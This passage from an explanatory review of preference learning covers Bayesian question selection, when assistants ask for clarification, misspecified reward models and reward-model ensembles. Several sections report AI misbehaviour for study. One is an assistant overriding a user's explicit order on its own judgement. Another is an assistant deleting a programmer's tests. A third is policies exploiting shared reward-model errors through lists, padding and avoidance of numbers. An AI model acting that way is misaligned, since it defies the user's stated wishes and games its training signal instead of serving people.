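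The agent found the true reward faster when it asked the same question in a batch of several environments. With a single environment, it came close to the best behaviour after about 50 questions but never identified the reward exactly. With batches, it identified the reward exactly after one to six questions. However, the designer has to answer each question separately for every environment, so they gave 10 to 30 answers in all. Liampas also tried asking for one answer per batch, but then the posterior never settled on a single reward function.

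When each batch introduced new features, the agent needed about 40 answers. This is the closest any of these methods comes to handling lava after deployment, and it works only if the agent can ask before a mistake does lasting damage.

### Following the words or the intention

Alice can predict what a literal assistant will do from what she wrote. If it books the wrong flight, she can find the fault in her instruction and correct it. The assistant also asks no questions and needs no model of how she makes mistakes. But it repeats her errors exactly, and it can go wrong in any situation she didn't foresee.

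An assistant that infers her intention may have to decide whether to obey her. Suppose she picked the day flight in one earlier choice, so the assistant gives the $3 overnight cost a probability of 0.86. She now orders a $6 overnight flight when an otherwise identical day flight costs $8. The order is evidence too, and it lowers the probability to 0.65. The average cost of the overnight flight is then $7.96, just under $8, so the assistant obeys. If she had picked the day flight twice before, the probability after the order would be 0.92 and the average cost $8.76, so the assistant would book the day flight despite her order.

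This is helpful if Alice clicked the wrong button. It is infuriating if she has to arrive by breakfast.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses this trade-off mathematically. A person repeatedly gives a robot orders, sometimes the wrong ones, and the robot learns about the person's goal from them. The paper proves that if the robot's model of the person is correct, choosing the action with the highest expected reward does at least as well on average as always obeying, and the two do equally well only if the person never makes a mistake. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn when to disobey.

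The proof doesn't cover a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about, such as arriving by breakfast. In simulations, such a robot disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Including irrelevant features made the robot more obedient and did less harm than omitting relevant ones. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

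Asking Alice to confirm an unusual order would avoid both mistakes, but it may not be worth interrupting her over flights this cheap, since the wrong booking costs her at most $2. Asking is far easier to justify before driving through lava or deleting a programmer's tests.

### From short lists to neural networks

These methods have mostly been tested on goals that are simple to write down. Mindermann and colleagues exactly updated the probability of each of a million candidates, while the others used finite sets or samples of weights for a few known features. A deep reward model has far more possible settings than any such list can cover.

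The likelihood is also hard to compute, because it depends on the behaviour that each reward function would produce. Mindermann and colleagues could calculate this behaviour in advance for their pool of 100 options. For a language model, the same calculation could mean training 100 policies. A developer could instead generate a fixed set of responses and find the one that each reward model scores highest. Double Thompson sampling, which Google DeepMind used to choose comparisons, already does this with two reward models at a time. However, it draws both models from the posterior, so it would rarely offer an option like the $8 flight, which Alice's assistant found by deliberately ignoring stops.

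As another shortcut, Mindermann and colleagues suggest that the candidates share all but the last layer of a network. Each candidate is then a short list of weights, as in methods that keep a language model fixed and learn only a final scoring layer.

The same reasoning could apply to an existing reward model. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the intended reward as unknown and gives a network fitted to people's choices as an example of a proxy for it. The comparisons used in training would then correspond to Alice's map. The reward model's scores would be good evidence of the intended reward for responses similar to those people had compared, and weak evidence for other responses.

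*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) uses neural networks to interpret instructions in a flight-booking game, where one player has hidden preferences and tells the other which flight to book. If the player asks for "the JetBlue flight" and that flight is expensive, the choice alone suggests that they might like expensive flights, but the wording suggests that they care about the airline. The researchers trained networks to estimate how likely a person is to use certain words, either to point out a flight or to describe their preferences, and used Bayes' rule to infer those preferences.

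This method was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than methods that treated the words only as a way of naming a flight. But Lin and colleagues tested it on the 91 games, out of 813, in which the players had communicated best. The networks made the interpretation of language more flexible, but the preferences were still simple. Each consisted of eight weights with five possible values each, or 390,625 combinations, fewer than in the experiments with active questions.

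*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) compares the responses of two language models and uses variational inference to approximate a posterior over the reward weights that would explain the difference. A wide posterior means that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The evidence consists only of responses and includes no written instruction to interpret.

A language model given the instruction and the answers may not update its own beliefs correctly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether language models can do this kind of Bayesian inference in two artificial environments. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' beliefs diverged substantially from the correct posterior after only a few pieces of evidence. When the models also chose which experiments to run, the probability they gave to the true hypothesis fell more than 30 percentage points behind an exact Bayesian learner's.

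## Can a system ask about goals in ordinary language?

If Alice has to arrive by breakfast, she can tell her flight-booking assistant so in one sentence. She might have to answer many questions comparing flights before the assistant could infer the same thing. A language model can hold a conversation in ordinary language without retraining, since everything it has learned about her is in the text of the conversation.

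*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) still chooses each question by information gain, but the unknown θ is now a description of one user's preferences instead of the weights of a reward model. BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that grew out of Lindley's work.

### How BED-LLM chooses a question

Each turn of the conversation has five steps:

1. The language model lists possible descriptions of the user. In the film experiment below, each description is a paragraph about someone's tastes.
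2. For each description, the model estimates how likely such a user would have been to give each of the earlier answers. It discards the description if any of these probabilities is below 0.2. The survivors all count as equally likely, and they stay on the list until an answer contradicts them.
3. The model proposes a varied set of multiple-choice questions.
4. For every question and description, the model predicts the probability of each possible answer. The system uses these predictions to calculate each question's information gain, as in BALD.
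5. The system asks the question with the highest gain and adds the answer to the conversation.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a game in which the system has to guess a famous person who is already known to be male and born in the 20th century. The numbers are made up for the example.

| Question | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
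| Was he born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Was he born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The last two questions both have unpredictable answers. Knowing who the person is would settle whether he is European, but would hardly help to predict his taste in metal. Similarly, a question about ice cream is useless for finding out which films someone likes, because knowing his taste in films would hardly help to predict his answer.

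The filtering in step 2 is necessary because language models are bad at keeping track of what they have been told. After being told that the person was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. When the researchers drew 200 guesses independently, most were the same few famous names. BED-LLM therefore prompts the model for a varied list of guesses all at once.

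However, the filter is harsher than Bayes' rule, and a single careless answer can permanently rule out the right description. Suppose two descriptions are equally likely before the user answers, and the answer has a probability of 0.15 under the first and 0.85 under the second. Bayes' rule would leave the first description with a probability of 0.15, and later answers could raise it again. BED-LLM drops it for good, because every new candidate must pass the same test against the whole conversation.

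### Why the questions are multiple choice

The two versions of the information gain formula, one using uncertainty about θ and the other uncertainty about answers, are equal if all the probabilities come from one consistent model. A language model's probabilities are not consistent in this way, because they change depending on whether it writes the description or predicts the answer first.

Choudhury and colleagues use uncertainty about answers because a language model can give sensible probabilities for five options. The entropy of a whole paragraph is much harder to estimate, and it partly measures how many ways the same taste can be worded. In their guessing games, measuring uncertainty about the hidden item directly gave worse results with every model. Playing 100 games this way also took 41 hours, compared with two and a half for BED-LLM.

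To measure uncertainty over free-text answers, a system must recognise when two texts mean the same thing. *CLAIM* (2026) simulates a user's reply to each possible clarifying question, has several language models answer the original request using that reply, and groups their answers by meaning. It picks the question that most reduces the entropy across the groups. If the answers were evenly split between two meanings before the reply and all agree after it, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.

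For a coding assistant, Choudhury and colleagues suggest measuring uncertainty about what the program should output instead of about the code itself. Many different programs do the same thing, and the user may not care which one they get.

### Guessing games and film tastes

Choudhury and colleagues first tested BED-LLM on 20 Questions, where a player tries to identify a hidden item by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. They used 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things. The player was a language model that was told only the category. Another copy of the same model, or a different model, was given the item and answered the questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o identified the item.

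| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Prompting with step-by-step reasoning | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Question that splits the list most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM without subtracting answer noise | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| BED-LLM without filtering | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM, but the language model picks the question by its own judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |

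BED-LLM had the highest success rate with all six language models in all three categories, beating prompting alone by an average of 40 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 37.4). Its success still depended heavily on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, it identified only 26% of the targets in the "things" category. Without filtering, GPT-4o did worse than with prompting alone in two of the three categories, so calculating information gain from unreliable beliefs can be worse than not calculating it.

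In the second experiment, which was about preferences, OpenAI's o3 model turned the film ratings of 200 real people into paragraphs describing their tastes. A language model then played each user, guided by that user's paragraph. The questioner asked five questions, each with four specific options and "none of the above". After every answer, it recommended ten films, and the model playing the user rated each one from 1 to 5.

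BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from prompting alone, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model. The improvement was smaller than in 20 Questions. It disappeared when the answer noise was left out, probably because questions about taste have less definite answers than questions about animals.

No real user took part. The same model answered the questions and rated the films, using one consistent paragraph for both. The ratings therefore measure how well the films fit the paragraph, and the person behind it might have disagreed with them.

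*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) reported preregistered experiments with people. A language model asked users open-ended questions about validating email addresses, recommending content and moral judgements. Their answers often predicted their preferences more accurately than prompts they wrote or labels they gave to examples chosen by active learning. Answering the questions took similar or less mental effort and brought up new considerations. But Choudhury and colleagues regard this approach as equivalent to prompting alone, so the result supports asking people open-ended questions but doesn't show that information gain is the best way to choose those questions.

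### Training a model to ask good questions

With a 72-billion-parameter model, BED-LLM took about 89 seconds per animal-guessing game, compared with 16 for prompting alone. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) amortises the slow calculation, which means doing it in advance, during training, so that the trained model can write a good question straight away.

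They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 20 Questions games about 1,000 items. At each point in a game, the model writes eight possible continuations, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The score has two parts:

- the information gain of the next question, calculated in the same way as in BED-LLM;
- the outcome of the next three questions, with 5 points for a correct guess and −1 for any other question.

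Only the outcome counted for the first half of training, because the models had rarely made specific guesses. The researchers then tested the models on categories left out of training. A larger Qwen model gave the answers.

| Model and category | Before training | After training | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| 7B, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 14B, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
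| 14B, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

The trained models were 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM. In one game where the hidden animal was a honey bee, the untrained 14B model asked about deer, pigs, sheep, rodents, horses and so on until it ran out of questions. The trained model first asked whether the animal was a mammal and found the answer in 11 questions.

The BED-LLM column comes from a reimplementation. With the 14B model, the reimplementation did worse on animals than using no method, which never happened in Choudhury and colleagues' own experiments. These smaller models may produce worse lists of candidates, or the two implementations may differ. The success rates aren't directly comparable, because Choudhury and colleagues checked the player's best guess after every turn without using up a question.

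It is also unclear how much the information gain reward contributed, because Hartmann and colleagues leave it to future work to separate its effect from that of the outcome reward. The 7B model learned to make specific guesses earlier, but the outcome reward alone would encourage that.

The skill transferred only weakly to MediQ, a test in which a model questions a simulated patient before answering a medical question. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and its rate of committing to a wrong answer fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The 14B model's accuracy barely changed, and its rate of committing to a wrong answer rose from 20.7% to 22.2%. Hartmann and colleagues didn't test questions about preferences.

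A trained questioner is also harder to check because it produces only the question. BED-LLM also produces a list of candidate descriptions and a score for each question, so a developer can see why it asked something. If the trained model has learned a bad habit, such as asking for details that don't matter, no low score will reveal it, and correcting it may take more training. The reward was information gain calculated from the model's own beliefs, so the model would not have learned to ask about possibilities missing from those beliefs.

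### What a sentence can add

The answer to a comparison supplies at most 1 bit of information, and the answer to a question with five options at most 2.3 bits. A sentence can supply much more, including a consideration the system had not represented. When Alice mentions breakfast, the language model can include it in the next list of descriptions. A reward model built on price, stops and overnight travel cannot represent arrival times. A neural network that takes the full flight details as input could learn about them, but only from comparisons in which the arrival time matters.

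However, information gain is a poor guide to finding missing considerations. Suppose none of the descriptions of Alice mentions when she has to arrive. They all predict her answer to "When do you need to be there?" equally badly, so the question scores close to zero, like the one about ice cream. If she picks "none of the above" for some other question, the assistant learns that its options were incomplete but not what was missing. An open question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" could reveal it, but the assistant would need a separate reason to ask, because it can't calculate the value of an answer that none of its descriptions predicts.

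The assistant also has to interpret the answer. "I'd rather not fly overnight" could be a mild preference or a firm rule. When a reward model learns from comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula specifies how strongly each answer counts, and developers can test the result on thousands of other comparisons. In a conversation, how strongly a sentence counts depends on the language model's estimate of what different users would say. A short conversation provides few answers for testing that estimate.

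Choudhury and colleagues describe another group's compromise. A language model proposes the features that might matter, and a linear Bradley-Terry model learns their weights. The uncertainty comes from a conventional statistical model, but the method suits only fairly well-defined problems.

### When to ask and when to act

Users don't like answering questions. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models this as a trade-off between the burden of answering and a better match to the user's preferences. In its example of planning a holiday, the language model has information about what is available and the user knows what they like, so neither can choose well alone.

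Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a rule from decision theory:

value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now.

The assistant asks the question with the highest value, provided that the value exceeds the cost of asking. Otherwise it acts.

The earlier choice between a $6 overnight flight and an $8 day flight shows how this works. Overnight travel is again equally likely to cost Alice nothing extra or $3, and we assume she would answer correctly if asked which is true.

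| Choice | Cost if she doesn't mind | Cost if she minds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the overnight flight | $6 | $9 | $7.50 |
| Book the day flight | $8 | $8 | $8.00 |
| Ask, then book | $6 | $8 | $7.00 |

Without asking, the assistant would book the overnight flight. That would be wrong half the time, and a wrong booking costs Alice $1, so the expected cost of not asking is $0.50. The assistant should ask if the interruption costs her $0.30, but book without asking if it costs her $1.

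If every price and preference were 100 times larger, the question would be worth $50, although the answer would still provide 1 bit. If the day flight cost $10, the overnight flight would be cheaper for her either way, so the question would be worth nothing even though the answer would still provide 1 bit. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark on this distinction between how much information an answer provides and how much the question is worth. It calculates how much worse an assistant's plan could be if a fact stays hidden, and includes similar facts that leave the plan unchanged.

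Whether to ask also depends on how reliable the answer is. If Alice gives the right answer less than two-thirds of the time, the assistant would book the overnight flight whatever she said, so it shouldn't ask.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the user corrects a mistake afterwards. Suppose Alice can change her booking for free, but would pay $0.30 to avoid the trouble of changing it, the same as for answering a question. If the assistant books the overnight flight at once, she has to change it only half the time, so the average total is $7.15. If it asks first, the average total is $7.30, because she has to answer every time. But if changing flights costs $2, she would rather keep the overnight flight than change it, and asking is better again. Acting first also only helps if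 she notices the mistake in time, and she might not notice that an assistant has deleted tests until long afterwards.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their rule, in which questions and answers carry no penalty and the assistant is rewarded only for becoming more certain about what the user wants. They compared the two on ambiguous questions, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. With Llama-3.1-8B, their method reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, after 5.6 questions on average. Information gain used up to 9 questions without scoring above 0.54. When the user could also correct answers, their method needed 3.6 questions and corrections in total to score 0.57, while information gain needed 6.9 to score 0.58.

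They also tested simulated household tasks, such as cooking an omelette for someone who wants non-dairy milk but hasn't said so. When its prompt included examples of other users, their assistant satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. The users were also simulated, and the researchers call testing with real people an important next step.

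When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of ordinary language models, the models asked for clarification less often, so more general reasoning did not substitute for this calculation. The models seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to check whether they had understood the request.

The calculation depends on accurate probabilities. Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a game that combined guessing animals with diagnosing diseases, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. But with a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, which is worse than the 0 it would have scored by never asking. With accurate probabilities,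 the rule should do at least as well on average as acting immediately, so the language model probably overestimated the value of its questions. Its probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, although a correct diagnosis scored ten times as much as a correct animal guess.

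## When do more answers lead to a confident mistake about the goal?

Inaccurate probabilities can waste questions, as the language model's estimates for diseases probably did. They can also make a learner more certain of the wrong goal with every answer. A posterior divides all its probability among the reward models the learner considers, so one of them can end up with nearly all of it even if none describes what the person wants.

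Statisticians call this situation misspecification. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, list missing variables, wrong assumptions about noise and overly simple models among its common causes. They point out that misspecification affects active learning in two ways, because the learner uses the same model to interpret answers and choose questions.

### A feature the model lacks

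Suppose a person wants summaries to include the key figures from an article, but the learner considers only two reward models, one that rewards long summaries and one that rewards short ones. When a long summary is compared with a short one, the first model predicts that the person will pick the long one with probability 0.8, and the second predicts this with probability 0.2. Long summaries contain the figures more often, so the person picks the long one in 70 of 100 comparisons. Each of those 70 answers multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 4, and each of the other 30 divides them by 4. The odds end up at 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴ to 1, that the person prefers long summaries.

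The learner could expose the mistake by asking people to compare two summaries of equal length, only one of which includes the figures. But both models predict 0.5 for that pair, so its information gain is zero and the acquisition rule gives it no priority. Random selection would occasionally include such pairs, and a developer might notice that people always pick the summary with the figures.

According to *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025), more data makes the posterior concentrate on the candidate that is statistically closest to the process that generated the data. In the example, that candidate is the length model, because its prediction of 0.8 is closer to the true rate of 0.7. The closest candidate may still be a poor guide to what the person wants. A similar problem occurred in the Active Inverse Reward Design experiments when the learner wrongly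 assumed that the goal was a weighted sum of features.

A wrong prior usually does less harm than a wrong likelihood, which the learner applies again with every answer. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that the prior's influence fades as data accumulates.

A neural network that reads the whole text could represent the figures as well as the length. Larger models are less likely to miss a feature, but they can make it harder to notice when one is still missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) warns that a robot may explain people's behaviour fairly well with the wrong set of goals and mistake what it can't explain for slight noise. This is especially likely with flexible models, because one of the candidates nearly always fits. More varied data helps, since a single wrong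 candidate is less likely to explain all of it.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes that a robot should learn less from a correction that none of its candidate goals explains well. In tests, this significantly reduced unintended learning without making the robot worse at learning from relevant corrections. However, the method does not identify which feature is missing from the candidate goals.

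Trusting the answers less would not have prevented the mistake about length. If the learner assumed that people follow their preference for long or short summaries 70% of the time, its length model would predict the overall rate exactly. The odds in favour of length would still reach about 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1.

### Misjudged reliability

A learner can also consider the right goals but misjudge how often people make mistakes. Suppose it is deciding between two goals, and ten answers split 6 to 4 in favour of the first. If it assumes that people are right 95% of the time, each answer multiplies or divides the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Four answers on each side cancel out, and the remaining two leave odds of 19² = 361 to 1. If it assumes that people are right 60% of the time, each answer changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and the final odds are 2.25 to 1.

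The first learner gives the leading goal a probability of 99.7%, and the second gives it 69%. If people are in fact right 60% of the time, six or more of the ten answers will point to the wrong goal about 17% of the time. In those cases, the first learner will give the wrong goal a probability of at least 99.7%.

More answers would eventually correct this mistake, because the true goal is one of the candidates and the errors are random. But the learner may not ask for them. If it assumes answers are 95% accurate, the information gain from the next question falls from 0.71 bits at the start to 0.01 bits after the 6–4 split. If it assumes 60%, the gain falls only from 0.029 to 0.025 bits. A learner that stops asking when the gain drops below 0.02 bits would stop too early if it assumed 95% accuracy, but would continue if it assumed 60%.

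The 6–4 split suggests that people are right less than 95% of the time, because at that rate four or more mistakes in ten answers would happen only about once in 1,000 tries. A learner can use this evidence by treating reliability as unknown. If it starts by giving 95% and 60% equal probability, the same ten answers lead to odds of 2.26 to 1, almost the same as if it had used 60% from the start.

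*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) deals with outliers and wrong assumptions about noise by changing how the learner updates its beliefs. A simple version of generalised Bayesian inference raises each likelihood to a power below 1, so every answer counts for less. With a power of ½, the odds of 361 to 1 become 19 to 1. But the learner also learns more slowly from good answers.

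Liu and colleagues describe another safeguard, a "doubly robust" way to train a policy on comparisons. It uses a model of people's preferences and a model of the starting policy, and its estimates still converge on the right value if only one of the two models is correct.

### When people want different things

Many answers can also produce a confident mistake when nobody makes an error. Suppose that, compared with option B, option A gives 55% of people a benefit of 1 and costs the other 45% a loss of 5. Everyone votes for the option that is better for them, and A wins. But the average effect of A is

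0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 5 = −1.7,

so B is better on average.

After 100 answers that split 55 to 45 between A and B, a Bradley-Terry model estimates that A's reward is 0.20 higher than B's, with a standard error of 0.20. After 10,000 answers with the same split, the estimate is still 0.20, but the standard error is 0.02, so the learner is now very sure that A is better.

The claim that B is better assumes that we can measure different people's gains and losses on one scale. Someone who rejects this assumption can still say that most people prefer A, but not that B has the higher average welfare. The votes don't provide this scale, because the minority would vote the same way if they lost only 0.1 each, and A would then be better on average.

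Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank options by their average value to people, even with unlimited data. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who answered. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

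Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if the comparisons cover all pairs of options equally, Bradley-Terry training instead produces a reward model that ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. This ranking can be surprising even when the majority prefers the option with the highest average welfare. The table gives an example with three options and two groups of people.

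| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of people | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 40% of people | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average chance of beating another option | 60% | 70% | 20% |

A has the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the other options. But B ranks first because everyone prefers it to C.

This matters for active learning because an acquisition rule doesn't choose all pairs equally often. A ranks first if most questions compare A with B, but B ranks first if the questions are spread equally over all three pairs. The choice of questions can change which option ranks first even though everyone answers truthfully.

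People also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If just over a third of the larger group claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop below 60% and A would win.

The reward model still ranks options by their average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences. That hurts the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

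Distributional preference learning makes the reward model output a range of possible values for each response. When the range comes from disagreement, it does not shrink to a point as answers accumulate, as epistemic uncertainty does. The method was tested on the Anthropic dataset, in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the model was not told which was which. The model then scored pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The cautious version of the method scored each response at the 1st percentile of its range.

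| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, used cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method can show a developer where people disagree, but not how much each side has at stake. In the first example, the votes for A and B would look the same whether the minority lost 5 or 0.1. Developers would have to find out the stakes another way, such as by asking people how strongly they feel.

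### Choosing whom to ask

If people share a goal but differ in skill, the learner can give each person a reliability, β, which multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula.

When two options differ in reward by 1, an annotator whose β is 3 picks the better one 95% of the time, and an annotator whose β is 0.4 picks it 60% of the time. The learner can weight their answers accordingly and decide whom to ask next.

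*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) draws questions at random and, one step at a time, picks the annotator whose answer should teach the learner most. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, plan several steps ahead and include the price of each annotator. Their system also decides whether to ask a question or act on what it has already learned. On a task of recommending research papers, it did better than both a version that could not choose a specific annotator and methods that asked questions only during a fixed initial period. They used goals simple enough for exact Bayesian updates, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a neural network.

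More recent methods choose the comparison and the annotator together. The one Liu and colleagues describe also lets each annotator's reliability depend on the subject. A doctor, for example, might judge medical answers well but code poorly.

All of this assumes that disagreement comes from mistakes. Freedman and colleagues assume that all annotators want the same thing and leave conflicts of values to other work. If a learner with this assumption measured reliability by agreement with the majority, it would classify the 45% who lose from option A as unreliable. It would then query them less often, and the vote for A would look more decisive.

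Personalised reward models avoid this by using information about each annotator to predict that person's preferences. They keep the disagreement in the data, but someone still has to decide what the system should do when its users want different things, and collecting more answers doesn't settle that. Liu and colleagues list several possible targets, including the average preference, the preference of a subgroup, each individual's preference and a compromise that is robust to disagreement. They regard choosing between these as the central statistical challenge.

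### Questions the model can't learn from

Active learning can also use up answers on examples from which the model learns nothing. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight selection methods, including BALD, on questions about photographs, using five models and four datasets. The methods mostly did no better than random selection, and some did worse.

To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in the correct answer to each question during training. For 25% to 30% of the questions in the main dataset, confidence stayed low throughout. These questions formed groups that the models could not answer, such as questions that required reading text in the photograph or knowing what a symbol meant. The researchers call them collective outliers. They were rarely mislabelled.

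The selection methods picked these questions early and often. Uncertainty sampling chose them because the models' confidence was low, and BALD chose them because the models' predictions also disagreed. In theory, labels should settle this disagreement, but only if some setting of the model's weights gives the right answers.

When the researchers removed the half of the pool that was hardest to learn, active learning became two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter helped less, and removing a tenth helped least. This identifies the cause but isn't a practical remedy, because finding the outliers required labels for the whole pool. The researchers suggest training a classifier to recognise unlearnable examples as labels arrive, or letting the model abstain from questions it can't answer.

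They did not test preferences. A pool of comparisons could contain similar groups, for example pairs of answers that differ only in whether a calculation is correct, scored by a reward model that can't do the calculation. This problem differs from the question difficulty discussed earlier, because people may find these comparisons easy.

### Chosen answers are a biased sample

Even learnable questions can mislead a model if the learner picks an unusual selection of them. Tang and colleagues fitted a straight line to data from the curve

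y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x².

Suppose summaries range from 0 to 400 words, and a person likes 200-word summaries best and the shortest and longest equally little. A learner that assumes a straight-line relationship between length and how much the person likes a summary gets the most information from the two ends, since they determine the slope most precisely. It finds a value of 1 at both ends and concludes that every length has a value of 1.

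The average squared error of this line is 2.13. A line fitted to lengths chosen evenly across the range would also be flat, but at a height of 2.33, and its error would be 0.36, the lowest possible for a straight line. The other 1.78 comes entirely from the learner asking only at the two ends, and thousands more questions there would not reduce it. If the learner had assumed a curve of the right shape, questions at the ends and in the middle would have been enough to find it.

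One correction is to reweight the answers. If a type of question makes up 10% of the cases in which people will use the system but 40% of the learner's questions, each answer to it gets a weight of 0.25. This works only if the learner asks some questions of every type. In the example, reweighting the answers from the two ends would not reveal that the person likes 200 words best.

Tang and colleagues therefore also correct the choice of questions. Their first rule uses the score

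information gain × (1 − λ × D_after / D_before).

D measures how far the chosen questions are from the ones the model will face. It is calculated before and after adding the new question, and λ sets how much this matters. With λ at 0.5, a question with a gain of 0.40 that increases the distance by 10% scores 0.18. A question with a gain of 0.30 that reduces the distance by 30% scores 0.195, so the learner asks the second question.

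Their second rule also favours questions on which the model's errors should partly cancel out. To find these, they train another predictor to fit the same answers while disagreeing with the main one, and they favour questions on which the two differ. This rule had the lowest error in all three of their simulated tasks: fitting the curve, locating the source of a sound and choosing when to take blood samples after giving a drug. In the last two tasks, it also chose the least representative data, so how representative the data is can't be all that matters. The rules have settings that interact and need careful tuning, and nobody has yet shown that the rules help with human preferences.

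EPIG, the criterion based on information about predictions, considers which cases the model will be used on, but it estimates what an answer would tell us about them using a model that may be wrong. A simpler safeguard is to ask some questions chosen at random and keep the answers for testing. In the example, a few answers about summaries of 200 words would show that the straight line is wrong.

### How optimisation exploits the errors

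A reward model that is right on average can still mislead a policy, because the policy is optimized for high scores, and a score can be high by mistake. Suppose a language model writes 16 equally good responses, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring response will be overrated by about 0.88 on average. With 1,000 responses, the figure is about 1.6, and reinforcement learning searches much more thoroughly than this.

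Averaging an ensemble helps if its members make different mistakes. With five independent reward models, the expected overrating for 16 responses falls from 0.88 to 0.39. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, the expected overrating falls only to 0.68, and even an unlimited number of members would not bring it below 0.62.

Developers can also make an ensemble more cautious by subtracting the standard deviation of its scores from their average. Suppose five members give one response scores of 3, 3, 3, −2 and −2, and all give another response a score of 1. Both responses average 1, but after the subtraction the first scores −1.4 and the second still scores 1, so the policy learns to avoid the response on which the members disagree. If all five members are wrong about the second response, the subtraction doesn't correct the error, because their scores have a standard deviation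 of zero.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this with real preference data in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and turned each into five reward models per task. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate. But when the researchers used one of them to pick the best of several responses, the others gave its choices lower scores, especially those built on a different pretrained model. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that reward models built on the same pretrained model share its mistakes.

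For Reddit summaries, the researchers used the largest reward models to pick the best of many candidates, and a still larger reward model to judge the results. The chosen summaries beat ordinary ones 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Cautious scoring performed about the same as a plain average.

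Separate pretraining did not stop the policies from exploiting errors that all members shared:

- When trained to be helpful, the policy wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- When trained on summary quality, it wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the source.
- When trained for factual accuracy, it wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

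Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble estimates uncertainty fairly well for close calls but underestimates it for responses far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. They suspect that dropout and epistemic neural networks have the same weakness.

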